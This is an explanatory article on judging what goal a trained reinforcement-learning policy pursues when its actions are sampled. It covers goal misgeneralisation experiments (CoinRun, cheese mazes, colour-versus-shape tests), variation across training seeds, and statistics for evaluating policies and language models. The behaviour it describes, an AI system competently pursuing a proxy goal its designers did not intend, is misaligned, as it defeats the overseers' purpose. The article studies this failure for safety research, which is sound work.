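# Telling what a trained reinforcement-learning policy is aiming at when its actions are sampled

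## How a policy's random choices hide its goal

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system acts in an environment, sometimes receives rewards for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, now usually a neural network, that gives a probability to each action in each situation. When the policy runs, software picks one action at random according to those probabilities, the situation changes, and the policy produces new probabilities for the next action.

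Sampling a policy's actions at random makes its goal hard to infer from its behaviour. In a maze with an object at each end, the same policy starting from the same square may finish at the left-hand object in one run and the right-hand one in the next. Someone who saw only the first run would guess that the policy had learned to seek the left-hand object, and could easily be wrong. Researchers in AI safety care about such guesses because a policy can collect full reward in training while having learned to pursue something its designers never intended. They usually check for this by watching where the policy goes in unfamiliar surroundings.

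### Policies, rollouts and two kinds of evaluation

In a maze, a policy chooses from a short list of actions. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial on the field's basic concepts, calls this kind of policy categorical. At some junction it might give "up" a probability of 0.6, "right" 0.3, and "left" and "down" 0.05 each. For continuous actions, such as the force a motor applies, a common choice is a Gaussian policy, which samples actions around a mean. A rollout is one complete run of a policy, from the start of an episode to its end.

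An observer can run a trained policy with sampled evaluation, which draws each action from the policy's probabilities, or with deterministic evaluation, which always takes the most probable action (or the mean, for a Gaussian policy). At the junction above, deterministic evaluation yields "up" every time. *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, part of the manual for the training library Stable-Baselines3, recommends trying deterministic evaluation with algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), whose policies are random by default, because it often brings in more reward. It also recommends averaging reward over about 5 to 20 test episodes. This advice is about measuring performance, and the setting with the higher score need not be the one that better reveals a goal.

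Between the two settings lies a dial called temperature. The last layer of the network gives each action a a score z(a), and the software turns scores into probabilities by the formula

P(a) = exp(z(a)/T) / Σ exp(z(b)/T),

where the sum runs over all actions b and T is the temperature. At T = 1 the policy acts as trained. Raising T flattens the probabilities and lowering it sharpens them: a 0.60/0.40 choice becomes 0.55/0.45 at T = 2 and 0.69/0.31 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero the policy becomes deterministic.

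Training often includes an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. Their entropy is −Σ p log p, which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The training code adds a small multiple of this entropy to the quantity it maximises, which is one reason a fully trained policy is still somewhat random.

### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

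A policy's behavioural goal is the outcome that best predicts what the policy does across situations. This definition makes no claim about inner experience and does not require the network to represent the goal internally. Identifying the goal takes more than one situation, because several candidate goals often predict exactly the same behaviour in training.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of what a policy does when goals that fit its training equally well call for different actions. (An earlier version circulated in 2021 and used the term "objective robustness failure".) Their best-known case is CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. They always put the coin at the right-hand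 end, next to a wall, during training, and then moved it to random reachable places. The trained policy still dodged enemies as well as before, but it mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level.

This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy competently pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one the designers meant the training reward to teach. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from failures in which a policy loses its capabilities and gets stuck or dies. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses essentially the same definition of goal misgeneralisation.

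"The end of the level" is still ambiguous, because the policy might be heading for the wall or simply moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the player can pass through. The policy reached such a wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. "Move right" therefore predicts its behaviour better than "reach the wall" does, and learning this required a situation in which the two goals lead to different behaviour.

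The coin still had some influence on the policy, though. A policy that ignores coins will bump into some by chance, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Their trained policy missed it less often than that, even when every training level had the coin at the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the misgeneralisation.

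They also ran two maze experiments. In one, they trained a policy with a cheese reward always in the upper right corner, then varied the cheese's location, and the policy still went to the corner. When they let the cheese vary within a region around that corner during training, the policy kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. In the other experiment, they trained a policy to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time over 102 runs, which exclude mazes where the line blocked the way to the gem.

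Langosco and colleagues formally test whether a policy is "competent" by comparing two explanations of a recorded rollout. Under one, the policy is an agent pursuing some reward function R, and the rollout's probability is an average over candidate reward functions. Under the other, the policy is a device with fixed reactions to what it observes, and the probability is an average over possible devices. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and the agent explanation gives its rollouts, on average, the higher probability. A popular formula for the agent explanation makes a rollout's probability proportional to exp(R), where R is the reward that rollout collects. Poor routes are then exponentially less likely than good ones but still possible, so a policy can take a poor route by chance and still count as an agent.

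They checked the test on artificial rollouts in a 20-by-20 grid, where they could compute both sides of the comparison. The test assigned a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent to rollouts that went straight to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to rollouts that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start. They concede that the calculation is intractable for large and complex environments, so researchers are left to watch where policies end up. In slides for the conference, Langosco and colleagues describe the danger as "non-random failure, targeted at achieving a goal", but the evidence for such failure usually includes some randomness.

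### Three sources of variation

In some of the other 11% of the gem-or-line runs, the policy may have gotten stuck in a corner, which Langosco and colleagues report happened occasionally. We can't separate the other things that might have varied from one overall percentage alone.

Sampling actions makes a policy's rollouts differ, even in the same maze. If the network, maze and starting square are fixed and the environment has no randomness of its own, sampling causes every difference between rollouts. Choosing actions deterministically removes these differences.

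A policy's behavior can also vary because its environment varies. Computer-generated mazes differ in size, layout, background texture and the position of objects, and a policy can respond to those differences consistently. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found that a single trained network goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others. If an experimenter pools results across mazes, a policy that always takes the gem in nine layouts out of ten and never in the tenth looks the same as one that takes it nine times out of ten in every layout, even though only the second policy has any sampling noise.

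Layout can also produce false hits without any randomness. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tested a policy in mazes containing a yellow line, its training goal, and an invisible object. The policy stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line. They therefore treat reaching an object first in 80% of runs as full preference for it.

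The remaining source of variation is the training seed, the number that starts the random processes of training. It produces differences between networks rather than between runs of one network. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a simplified 5-by-5 maze, changing only the seed, which fixed each network's initial weights and its set of training mazes. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 unseen mazes. Given a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference and were just as competent. Given a green line and the yellow gem, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem.

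The proposed explanation is that the agents receive the picture as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, so a network can learn to find a yellow line through either one, and training favours neither. An agent that happened to use the green channel later goes for green objects. Of another 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

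Langosco and colleagues report that behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several seeds. The two findings are compatible, since agents that agree when choosing between a red line and a yellow gem can still differ when the line is green. So agreement between seeds on one test is weak evidence that they will agree on another.

Experimenters separate the sources of variation by choosing what to hold fixed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used the same 1,000 mazes for every agent, which makes the agents comparable but doesn't explain why one agent's runs split evenly between two objects. That agent might be choosing at random in every maze, or it might consistently go to one object in half the mazes and the other object in the rest. Distinguishing these cases requires running the agent repeatedly in individual mazes or inspecting its action probabilities.

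### A corridor with two arms

An invented example shows how much action sampling alone can change the outcome of a run. It uses one policy and one layout, so neither the environment nor the training seed varies. A corridor forks into a near arm, with an object 2 steps from the fork, and a far arm, with an object 10 steps from the fork. At the fork, the policy enters the near arm with probability 0.45 and the far arm with probability 0.55. Inside either arm, it steps toward the object with probability 0.6 and back toward the fork with probability 0.4. If it returns to the fork, it samples again with the same probabilities, and the run ends when it reaches an object.

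Choosing afresh is a realistic assumption for this family of policies. The networks that Langosco and colleagues trained had no memory and received only the current frame as input, so a policy that has backed out of an arm is in exactly the situation it was in at the start.

What matters is the chance that the policy, having entered an arm, reaches the object before it gets back to the fork. Number the squares outward, with the fork as square 0 and the object as square n, and write u(k) for that chance when the policy stands on square k. Then u(0) = 0 and u(n) = 1. On any square in between, the next step goes outward or back, so

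u(k) = 0.6·u(k+1) + 0.4·u(k−1).

Splitting the left-hand side into 0.6·u(k) + 0.4·u(k) and rearranging gives

u(k+1) − u(k) = r·[u(k) − u(k−1)], with r = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

Each square further out therefore adds two-thirds as much to the chance as the square before it did. The first increase, from the fork to square 1, is u(1) itself. The increases are then u(1), r·u(1), r²·u(1) and so on up to rⁿ⁻¹·u(1), and they have to add up to 1, because the chance rises from 0 at the fork to 1 at the object. Summing this geometric series gives u(1)·(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) = 1. With h(n) as the name for u(1) in an arm of length n,

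h(n) = (1 − r)/(1 − rⁿ).

This is the gambler's ruin problem from probability theory. For the near arm, h(2) = 0.60, which is the probability of an outward step, since one such step from the first square reaches the object. For the far arm, h(10) = 0.34.

Each visit to the fork now has three possible results. The policy enters the near arm and reaches the object there with probability 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.270. It enters the far arm and reaches the object there with probability 0.55 × 0.339 = 0.187. Otherwise, with probability 0.543, it comes back to the fork and faces the same odds again. The share of rollouts that end at the near object is therefore 0.270/(0.270 + 0.187), or 59%.

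Deterministic evaluation, which always takes the most probable action, gives the opposite result. The policy takes the far arm at the fork, steps outward every time, and reaches the far object after ten steps in every run. An observer using this method would report that the policy never goes to the near object, while an observer who sampled actions from the same network would report that it mostly does. Two sampled rollouts would end at different objects 48% of the time.

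The near object does well because its shorter arm gives the policy fewer chances to drift back to the fork and choose again. Even if the policy chose each arm with probability 0.5, it would reach the near object in 0.60/(0.60 + 0.339), or 64%, of rollouts, so noise alone looks like a preference for nearness. For the rollouts to split evenly, the policy would have to choose the far arm on about 64% of its visits to the fork. Running more rollouts does not help, because even ten thousand would only give a more precise estimate of the 59%.

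Changing the temperature changes the result a lot, even when the network stays the same. The table shows the results of applying the temperature formula to every choice in the corridor, both at the fork and inside the arms.

| Temperature | Chance of near arm at the fork | Chance of an outward step | Rollouts ending at the near object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 70% |
| 1 (as trained) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 59% |
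| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 32% |
| approaching 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The majority switches from one arm to the other somewhere between temperatures 1 and 0.5, even though the far arm is the more probable choice at the fork in every row.

The corridor example exaggerates the effect, because its policy steps backwards four times in ten and trained maze policies navigate much better than that. In the 5-by-5 mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, a trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, while an agent moving at random took 96. If the corridor policy stepped outward with probability 0.9, the even fork would give the near object 50.3% of rollouts, a difference too small to notice. With the 0.45/0.55 fork, the reversal disappears once the outward probability passes about 0.70. The size of the effect in a real network therefore depends on how random its individual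 steps are, and they may well be more random in unfamiliar mazes, which are the ones that test goals.

Nor does the arithmetic settle what this policy's goal is. A lean of 55 to 45 is slight, and one could reasonably say that the policy has no firm goal. Researchers respond to the problem in four ways, and in the corridor their answers differ:

- They can average over many sampled rollouts, as Brown and Young do with 100 episodes for each pair of objects, which here gives the near object 59%.
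- They can let the policy take only its most probable actions, which sends every run to the far object.
- They can skip the rollouts and read the probabilities directly from the network, which at the fork gives 0.45 against 0.55.
- They can treat the noise as part of the choice, usually by assuming that the policy is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value divided by a temperature; the near object then gets the higher value if the data are where rollouts end, and the far object does if the data are the choices at the fork.

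## Averaging over many runs

The simplest way to deal with a policy that behaves differently from run to run is to run it many times and report how often each outcome occurs. Someone who does this treats the 59% in the corridor example as the finding and doesn't look for a truer preference behind it.

The best argument for averaging over sampled runs is that people usually meet a deployed policy with its randomness switched on. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues point out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) that state-of-the-art language models rely on randomness to respond to a prompt, so the same prompt can bring different responses. Suppose the near object in the corridor is a hazard. Deterministic evaluation would predict no accidents, but the same policy deployed with sampling would have an accident in 59% of its runs. Whoever decides whether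 to deploy it needs to know that rate, and measuring it requires neither access to the network's internals nor a theory of how the policy makes choices.

Averaging also leaves the quantity it estimates unchanged. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reviews the usual ways to reduce randomness in a language model's test scores. Of these, only averaging over samples and fixing the random seed preserve the expected score, while lowering the temperature can change it. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives the example of a model answering true-or-false questions, with its chance of being right spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 across the questions. With sampling, it scores 2/3 on average. At temperature zero, it correctly answers every question on which that chance exceeds 1/2, which is 3/4 of them, so its score rises by about 8 percentage points although the network is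 the same. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature unless the purpose is to study the model at the new temperature.

### How many runs it takes

Write q for the chance that a rollout ends at the near object. The share of n independent rollouts that end there will differ from q by chance, and the typical size of the difference is the standard error,

SE = √(q(1 − q)/n).

When n is large, the observed share is within 1.96 standard errors of q about 95% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

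One rollout of the corridor policy is nearly worthless as evidence. If it ends at the near object, the exact 95% confidence interval for q runs from 2.5% to 100%. The corridor policy produces this result 59% of the time, and a policy with no lean towards either object would produce it half the time, so one such result barely helps to distinguish the two.

With 100 rollouts, the standard error is √(0.59 × 0.41/100) = 0.049, so the estimate is 59% plus or minus about 10 points, a range that still includes 50%. Brown and Young's preference rates are based on 100 episodes for each pair of objects, so they also have margins of error of up to about 10 points.

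An experimenter who wants to show that the corridor policy really does favour the near object should work out the number of runs in advance. By convention, the experimenter accepts a 5% risk of announcing a lean when there is none, and asks for an 80% chance (the "power" of the test) of detecting the lean if it exists. The number of runs is then

n = [(1.96·√(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84·√(q(1 − q)))/(q − 0.5)]²,

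where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For the corridor, with the unrounded q of 0.591, this gives about 230 rollouts. With only 100, the experimenter would miss the lean more often than not. A policy that reaches the near object 70% of the time needs only about 47 runs, and one that does so 55% of the time needs nearly 800.

Under this formula, enough runs will make any lean statistically significant. About 20,000 runs would distinguish a policy that reaches one outcome 51% of the time from one that reaches it half the time, but few people would call the 51% lean a goal. Wang makes the same point about two language models that answer 60% and 61% of questions correctly, and concludes that researchers need a separate standard for how large a difference must be to matter.

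### The trap of running each maze once

The arithmetic so far assumes a single layout. Experimenters usually also vary the maze, and often run the policy only once in each. The pooled results then don't show whether the policy is noisy or is responding consistently to the layout. With a single run in each of many randomly chosen mazes, a policy that has a 70% chance of reaching the cheese in every maze produces the same data as one that always reaches it in 70% of mazes and never does in the rest.

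To see why, let q be the chance of reaching the cheese in a particular maze, which may now differ from maze to maze, and let q̄ be its average. Score a run as 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Within one maze, sampling gives this score a variance of q(1 − q). By the law of total variance, the variance over all the runs is

mean of q(1 − q) + variance of q.

The first term equals q̄ − mean(q²), and the second equals mean(q²) − q̄². Their sum is q̄(1 − q̄), which depends only on the overall share. For both policies it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If two policies have the same share, the one with less noise inside each maze must therefore vary more between mazes, by the same amount.

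The two policies match in more than variance. Under either one, each run in a freshly drawn maze gives a 1 with probability 0.7, independently of the other runs, so no statistical test on the list of outcomes can tell them apart. Information about the mazes can help, because if the outcomes correlate with some feature of the layout, at least part of the variation comes from the mazes. The 2023 maze study ran a regression of outcomes on layout features.

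Running each maze twice solves the problem directly. The probability that exactly one of two independent runs reaches the cheese is 2q(1 − q), so the average rate of disagreement is twice the sampling part of the variance. Wang uses the same identity to measure how much a language model's answers to one question vary. The table adds a third, mixed policy, which reaches the cheese 90% of the time in three-quarters of mazes and 10% of the time in the others.

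| Policy (each reaches the cheese in 70% of runs) | Variance from sampling | Variance between mazes | Total | Two runs disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% chance in every maze | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 42% |
| 90% in three-quarters of mazes, 10% in the rest | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 18% |
| Always in 70% of mazes, never in the rest | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0% |

Twenty runs arranged in pairs can easily separate the extremes, although a thousand single runs cannot. If an experimenter runs the first policy twice in each of ten mazes, the chance that both runs agree in every maze is 0.58¹⁰, or 0.4%.

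Estimating the variance between mazes takes more care. With few runs per maze, the mazes' averages differ by chance, which inflates the variance of those averages. For the first policy, two runs per maze give averages of 0, 0.5 and 1 with a variance of 0.105, all of it sampling noise. Subtracting the sampling variance divided by the number of runs per maze, here 0.21/2, leaves zero. Wang tested a correction of this kind on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five answers per problem. Without the correction, estimates of the differences between problems had a typical error of 70%, even when he resampled the set to 2,000 problems.

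Wang also found a trade-off between the two kinds of variance in real data. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, he compared pairs of models at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures, but most of it came from sampling different answers to the same question at 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2.

### Correcting for repeated runs

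Repeated runs bring a problem of their own, because the simple standard error counts every run as independent. With m mazes and K runs in each, the variance of the overall share is

[variance of q + (mean of q(1 − q))/K]/m.

More runs per maze shrink only the second term. Suppose the policy that either always or never reaches the cheese in a given maze is run ten times in each of ten mazes. The simple formula with n = 100 gives a standard error of 4.6 points, but the true figure is √(0.21/10), or 14.5 points, because the nine repeats in each maze add no information.

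Miller considers a case where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Going from one answer per question to two cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Four answers cut it by half and six by five-ninths, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. If the total number of runs is fixed, running as many mazes as possible once each gives the most precise estimate of the overall share. But this design can't distinguish a noisy policy from a consistent one. Two runs per maze is a reasonable compromise, because halving the number of mazes makes the standard error at worst 1.4 times as large.

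For data that come in groups, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²)·Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)).

Here s is the score of a run, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different runs i and j from the same maze. If runs in the same maze tend to agree, most of these products are positive and the error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the simple formula still holds.

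Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models with and without accounting for the way some tests group their questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, a factor of 3.05. The factor was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in several languages, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

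*evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for comparing evaluations of language models, warns that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. It also cites Miller's threefold figure as if it applied to repeated answers to one question, but Miller measured it on different questions about a shared passage. The same formula covers both cases, but the correction for repeats depends on how consistently the policy reaches or misses the cheese in each maze. With ten runs per maze, the factor is 1 for the first policy in the table, about 2.5 for the mixed one and 3.2 for the one that always or never reaches the cheese in a given maze.

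None of this matters to someone who only cares about one particular maze, because the runs in that maze are all the evidence and the simple formula is correct. For a claim about mazes in general, the choice of mazes adds uncertainty even if the policy has no randomness. Wang illustrates this with two models that answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions correctly, where each model gives the same answers every time. A different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order, since each total has a standard deviation of about 5 across sets of questions.

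### More runs do not replace more training seeds

An average over a million rollouts of one network describes only that network. The colour-and-shape study by Ramanauskas and Şimşek shows this most clearly, because they trained over 1,000 agents and tested them on over 10 million episodes. They could train so many because simplifying the maze cut the GPU time for a training run from about 40 hours to about 40 minutes.

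With 1,000 runs for each pair of objects, the simple standard error of an agent's preference rate is at most 1.6 percentage points. When the choice was between a green line and a yellow gem, the rates differed between seeds by far more than that. Running each agent another 1,000 times would have measured its preference rate more precisely but given no information about what the next seed would produce.

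Wang's analysis explains why the two kinds of randomness behave differently. When a model answers each question with fresh random numbers, lucky and unlucky answers tend to cancel over many questions. A training seed affects the answers to all the questions together, so its effect doesn't cancel, and averaging it away requires training more networks.

Having few seeds is a bigger problem when the behaviour is rare. One agent in 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If the true rate is 1 in 512, an experimenter who trains five agents has about a 1% chance of getting one like it, and would need to train about 1,530 for a 95% chance. The rate itself is very uncertain, because one case in 512 is compatible with anything from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also searched for oddities across 11 pairs of objects, so it isn't surprising that they found some.

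Such a search can also turn up noise. Agent-6406 (the number is its training seed) slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, a circle that no consistent ranking allows. The shares were between 45% and 50%, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss the circle as almost certainly a statistical artefact. That seems right. A share of 45% in 1,000 runs is about three standard errors from an even split, which would be striking in an agent chosen beforehand. But 512 agents with three comparisons each give 1,536 shares, and if no agent had any preference, about two would be that far from even by chance. An agent with no preferences would also show a circle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of three results are circular.

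More runs don't correct a flaw in the test either. Langosco and colleagues found that their policy chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of 102 runs, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then noticed that the software shrinks each image before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 mazes, the shrinking made the line vanish in about half and the gem in about 20%. Some of the 89% may therefore reflect which object was visible, and ten thousand more runs in the same mazes would reproduce the same bias with a smaller margin of error.

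### Averaging reward

Researchers can also average the reward a policy collects. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues did this to compare training methods in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). In one of their environments, a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a 13-by-13 maze. When most training mazes have the cheese in the top-left corner, going to the corner works nearly as well as going to the cheese. They varied the proportion of training mazes with the cheese in a random position, from none to all.

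In one study, researchers tested each policy by generating 256 mazes with randomly placed cheese, running the policy for 512 steps and averaging its return, the reward it collects in an episode. They then averaged the results over eight networks trained with different seeds. Policies trained the ordinary way, on a fixed mix of mazes, misgeneralised until about 10% of the training mazes had randomly placed cheese. Methods that kept returning to the mazes where the policy fell furthest short of the best possible return prevented this failure when only 1% of the mazes had it placed randomly.

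A low return doesn't establish that a policy has the wrong goal, because a policy that gets lost also collects little reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore calculated two more averages. The first was the return in mazes with the cheese in the corner, which was high for policies trained by every method, so they could navigate. The second was the reward each policy would have earned in the test mazes for reaching the corner, which was high where the return from cheese was low. Together, the three averages are good evidence of goal misgeneralisation.

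An average over 256 mazes can fail to distinguish a policy that is unreliable everywhere from one that fails only in certain mazes. To look into this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built 122 mazes with the same walls and starting square, changing only the position of the cheese. They ran each policy for 512 steps in each maze, enough for at least four episodes, since an episode lasts at most 128 steps. Coloured maps of the average return show that some policies succeed for most cheese positions but have "blind spots", positions where they tend to miss the cheese. Each map comes from only the first of the eight seeds, so it describes a single network.

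The main comparison uses standard errors across seeds, which is the right choice for a claim about training methods. But the bands on the graphs show one standard error, and the experiments used few seeds, with eight for the cheese-in-the-corner mazes and five and three for two other environments. Using the t-distribution, a 95% interval is 2.4 times as wide as the band with eight seeds and 4.3 times as wide with three. Small gaps between methods in the three-seed environment could easily be due to chance.

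### Sharing random numbers between policies

Comparing two policies takes fewer runs if both face the same mazes, because a hard maze then lowers both scores and its effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Wang gives figures for HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. If two language models score around 50%, a difference has to reach about 11 points to be significant when the analysis ignores that they answered the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

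Corvelo Benz and colleagues give both models the same random numbers. Their software draws one random number for each option, adds it to the logarithm of that option's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. If the numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, the software picks each option with exactly the probability the model gave it. Identical models given the same numbers always make the same choice, so any difference in their results must come from a difference between the models.

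The saving follows from an identity that Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove. For scores A and B,

variance of A − B with separate numbers = variance of A − B with shared numbers + 2·Cov(A, B),

where Cov(A, B) is the covariance of the scores under shared numbers, which is positive when the two models tend to succeed and fail together. The average difference is the same either way.

Suppose one policy takes the near arm at the fork in the corridor with probability 0.45 and another takes it with probability 0.55. With separate random numbers, the variance of the difference between their choices is 0.2475 + 0.2475 = 0.495. With shared random numbers, the second policy takes the near arm whenever the first does, so they differ only 10% of the time and the variance falls to 0.10 − 0.10² = 0.09. The experimenter then needs less than a fifth as many trials for the same precision.

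The savings in practice were smaller but still useful. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared two Llama language models, with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about college computer science. Using the same random numbers for both models gave the same precision with 40% fewer samples. The saving reached 75% for models that were more alike, but there was essentially no saving for very different models, because their scores were uncorrelated.

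Once two policies in a maze take different actions, they stand on different squares, and the same random numbers then feed unrelated decisions. The saving in runs is probably smaller on long routes, though it need not disappear. Corvelo Benz and colleagues report similar results on mathematics and programming problems, where the answers are much longer than a single letter.

Sharing random numbers between models can change a result as well as its precision if researchers count wins instead of averaging scores. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers that six models gave to 500 questions. With separate numbers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place, winning 38.6% and 38.3% of their comparisons. With shared numbers, more individual comparisons ended in ties, the win rates fell to 36.7% and 35.6%, and only the original ranked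 first. The researchers suggest that an apparent advantage under separate numbers may be partly luck. But deployed models don't share random numbers, so the win rates from separate numbers are the relevant ones for predicting what users will see.

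## Judging a policy by its most probable actions

Sharing random numbers lets an experimenter compare policies with fewer runs, but each policy's runs still differ from one another. Deterministic evaluation removes those differences. In the corridor, however, its result contradicts the average, so anyone who relies on it needs a reason to trust that result.

The best reason to judge a policy by its most probable actions is that the randomness was there to help it learn. A policy that always takes its most probable action gathers no data on whether another would bring more reward, so training algorithms make it try other actions. After training, these extra actions only obscure what the policy learned. On this view, a policy that turns left 55% of the time has learned to turn left, and the other 45% is left over from training.

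The argument works best when the programmer sets the randomness by hand. In deep Q-learning, a network estimates the long-run reward of each action. During training, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. The network has no influence on ε, so setting ε to zero leaves exactly what the network learned. The argument is weaker for the maze policies, whose probabilities all come from the trained network. Training could have raised 0.55 to 0.99 but didn't. Perhaps the entropy bonus prevented this, or perhaps the two actions earned about the same reward, in which case the 0.55 is itself something the policy learned.

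### Deterministic evaluation in practice

At least one widely used library, Stable-Baselines3, evaluates policies deterministically by default. Its *Evaluation Helper* documents a function that runs a policy for 10 episodes and averages the reward, using deterministic actions unless the user specifies otherwise. The library's manual also warns that reward recorded during training, when most algorithms are still exploring, underestimates how well the agent can do.

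Always taking the most probable action sometimes lowers reward. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that agents playing Atari games tend to score higher when they keep a little ε-randomness than when they always take the action they estimate to be best.

Another argument for the method, which doesn't depend on reward, is that its results are repeatable. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to measure how much each source of randomness in training affects the finished network. They trained groups of five networks on the Atari game Breakout, varying one source of randomness in each group. They then tested the networks without random actions, so that any difference in score would come from the networks themselves.

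Their version of Breakout had no randomness of its own, so 100 such tests from one starting point would have produced the same game 100 times. To create 100 different starting points, they generated 1,000 random sequences of 55 to 95 moves, used a trained network to rank the resulting positions, and drew 100 sequences at random from the best 250. Every network then played from the same 100 positions.

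The usual alternative is to keep some random actions during testing and fix the random seed. Nagarajan and colleagues object that once two networks choose different actions, the same random numbers are applied in different situations, so the scores again reflect luck as well as the networks' decisions.

### How much reward switching off the noise can cost

For one class of policies there is a proof that deterministic evaluation can't change the average reward by much. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, study policies that compute an action μ(s) for the situation s and add random noise ε to it, with fresh noise at every step. The noise averages zero, and its expected squared length is at most dσ², where d is the number of dimensions of the action (for example, the number of motors) and σ is the size of the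 noise. Write J(on) for the expected return with noise and J(off) for the expected return without it. Then

|J(off) − J(on)| ≤ L·√d·σ.

The constant L measures how sensitive the return is to changes in the actions. Suppose that changing the action at step t by some distance changes the expected return by at most Lₜ times that distance. The average length of the noise is at most √d·σ, so the noise at step t changes the expected return by at most Lₜ·√d·σ. Adding this up over all steps gives the bound, where L is the sum of the Lₜ.

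*Convergence Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods with Dynamic Stochasticity* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2025) includes a one-step problem that is convenient for checking the bound. The reward equals the action if the action is positive and is zero otherwise, and the policy's noiseless action is 0. Without noise, the policy earns no reward. With noise spread evenly on both sides of zero, it earns 0.43σ on average, because positive actions are rewarded and negative ones aren't penalized. Here L and d are both 1, so the bound is σ, and the true difference is a bit less than half the bound.

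In the 2024 paper, Montenegro and colleagues also bound how much worse a policy can be than the best deterministic policy if it trains with noise and then runs without it. If training finds the best policy for that level of noise, the shortfall is at most 2L·√d·σ. They construct a case where it is at least 0.28L·√d·σ, so nobody can improve the general bound by more than a factor of about seven.

The proof needs several assumptions:

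- Actions are continuous quantities, such as forces or steering angles.
- The noise has the same distribution in every situation, and its size stays fixed during training.
- A small change in the action makes only a small change in the reward and in the probabilities of what happens next.

Even then the bound can be loose, because L can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ = 0.99. Here γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step it is delayed.

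The 2025 paper relaxes the requirement of fixed noise. If changing σ only rescales the noise, going from σ₁ to σ₂ changes the expected return by at most L·√d·|σ₁ − σ₂|. Montenegro and colleagues use this to justify a training method that lowers the noise on a schedule, so that little noise remains to be switched off when training ends. Many practitioners instead let training adjust the noise along with the policy's other parameters, which doesn't guarantee that the final noise is small.

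One experiment compared the approaches on a simulated swimming robot. When noise was added to the actions, switching it off after training lowered the return of policies with self-adjusted noise by 1.19 points and raised the return of policies trained on the two schedules by 0.44 and 0.33. Even so, the policies with self-adjusted noise had the highest return once the noise was off, about 50 compared with 29 for both schedules. Each figure is an average of only five training runs, whose results varied a lot.

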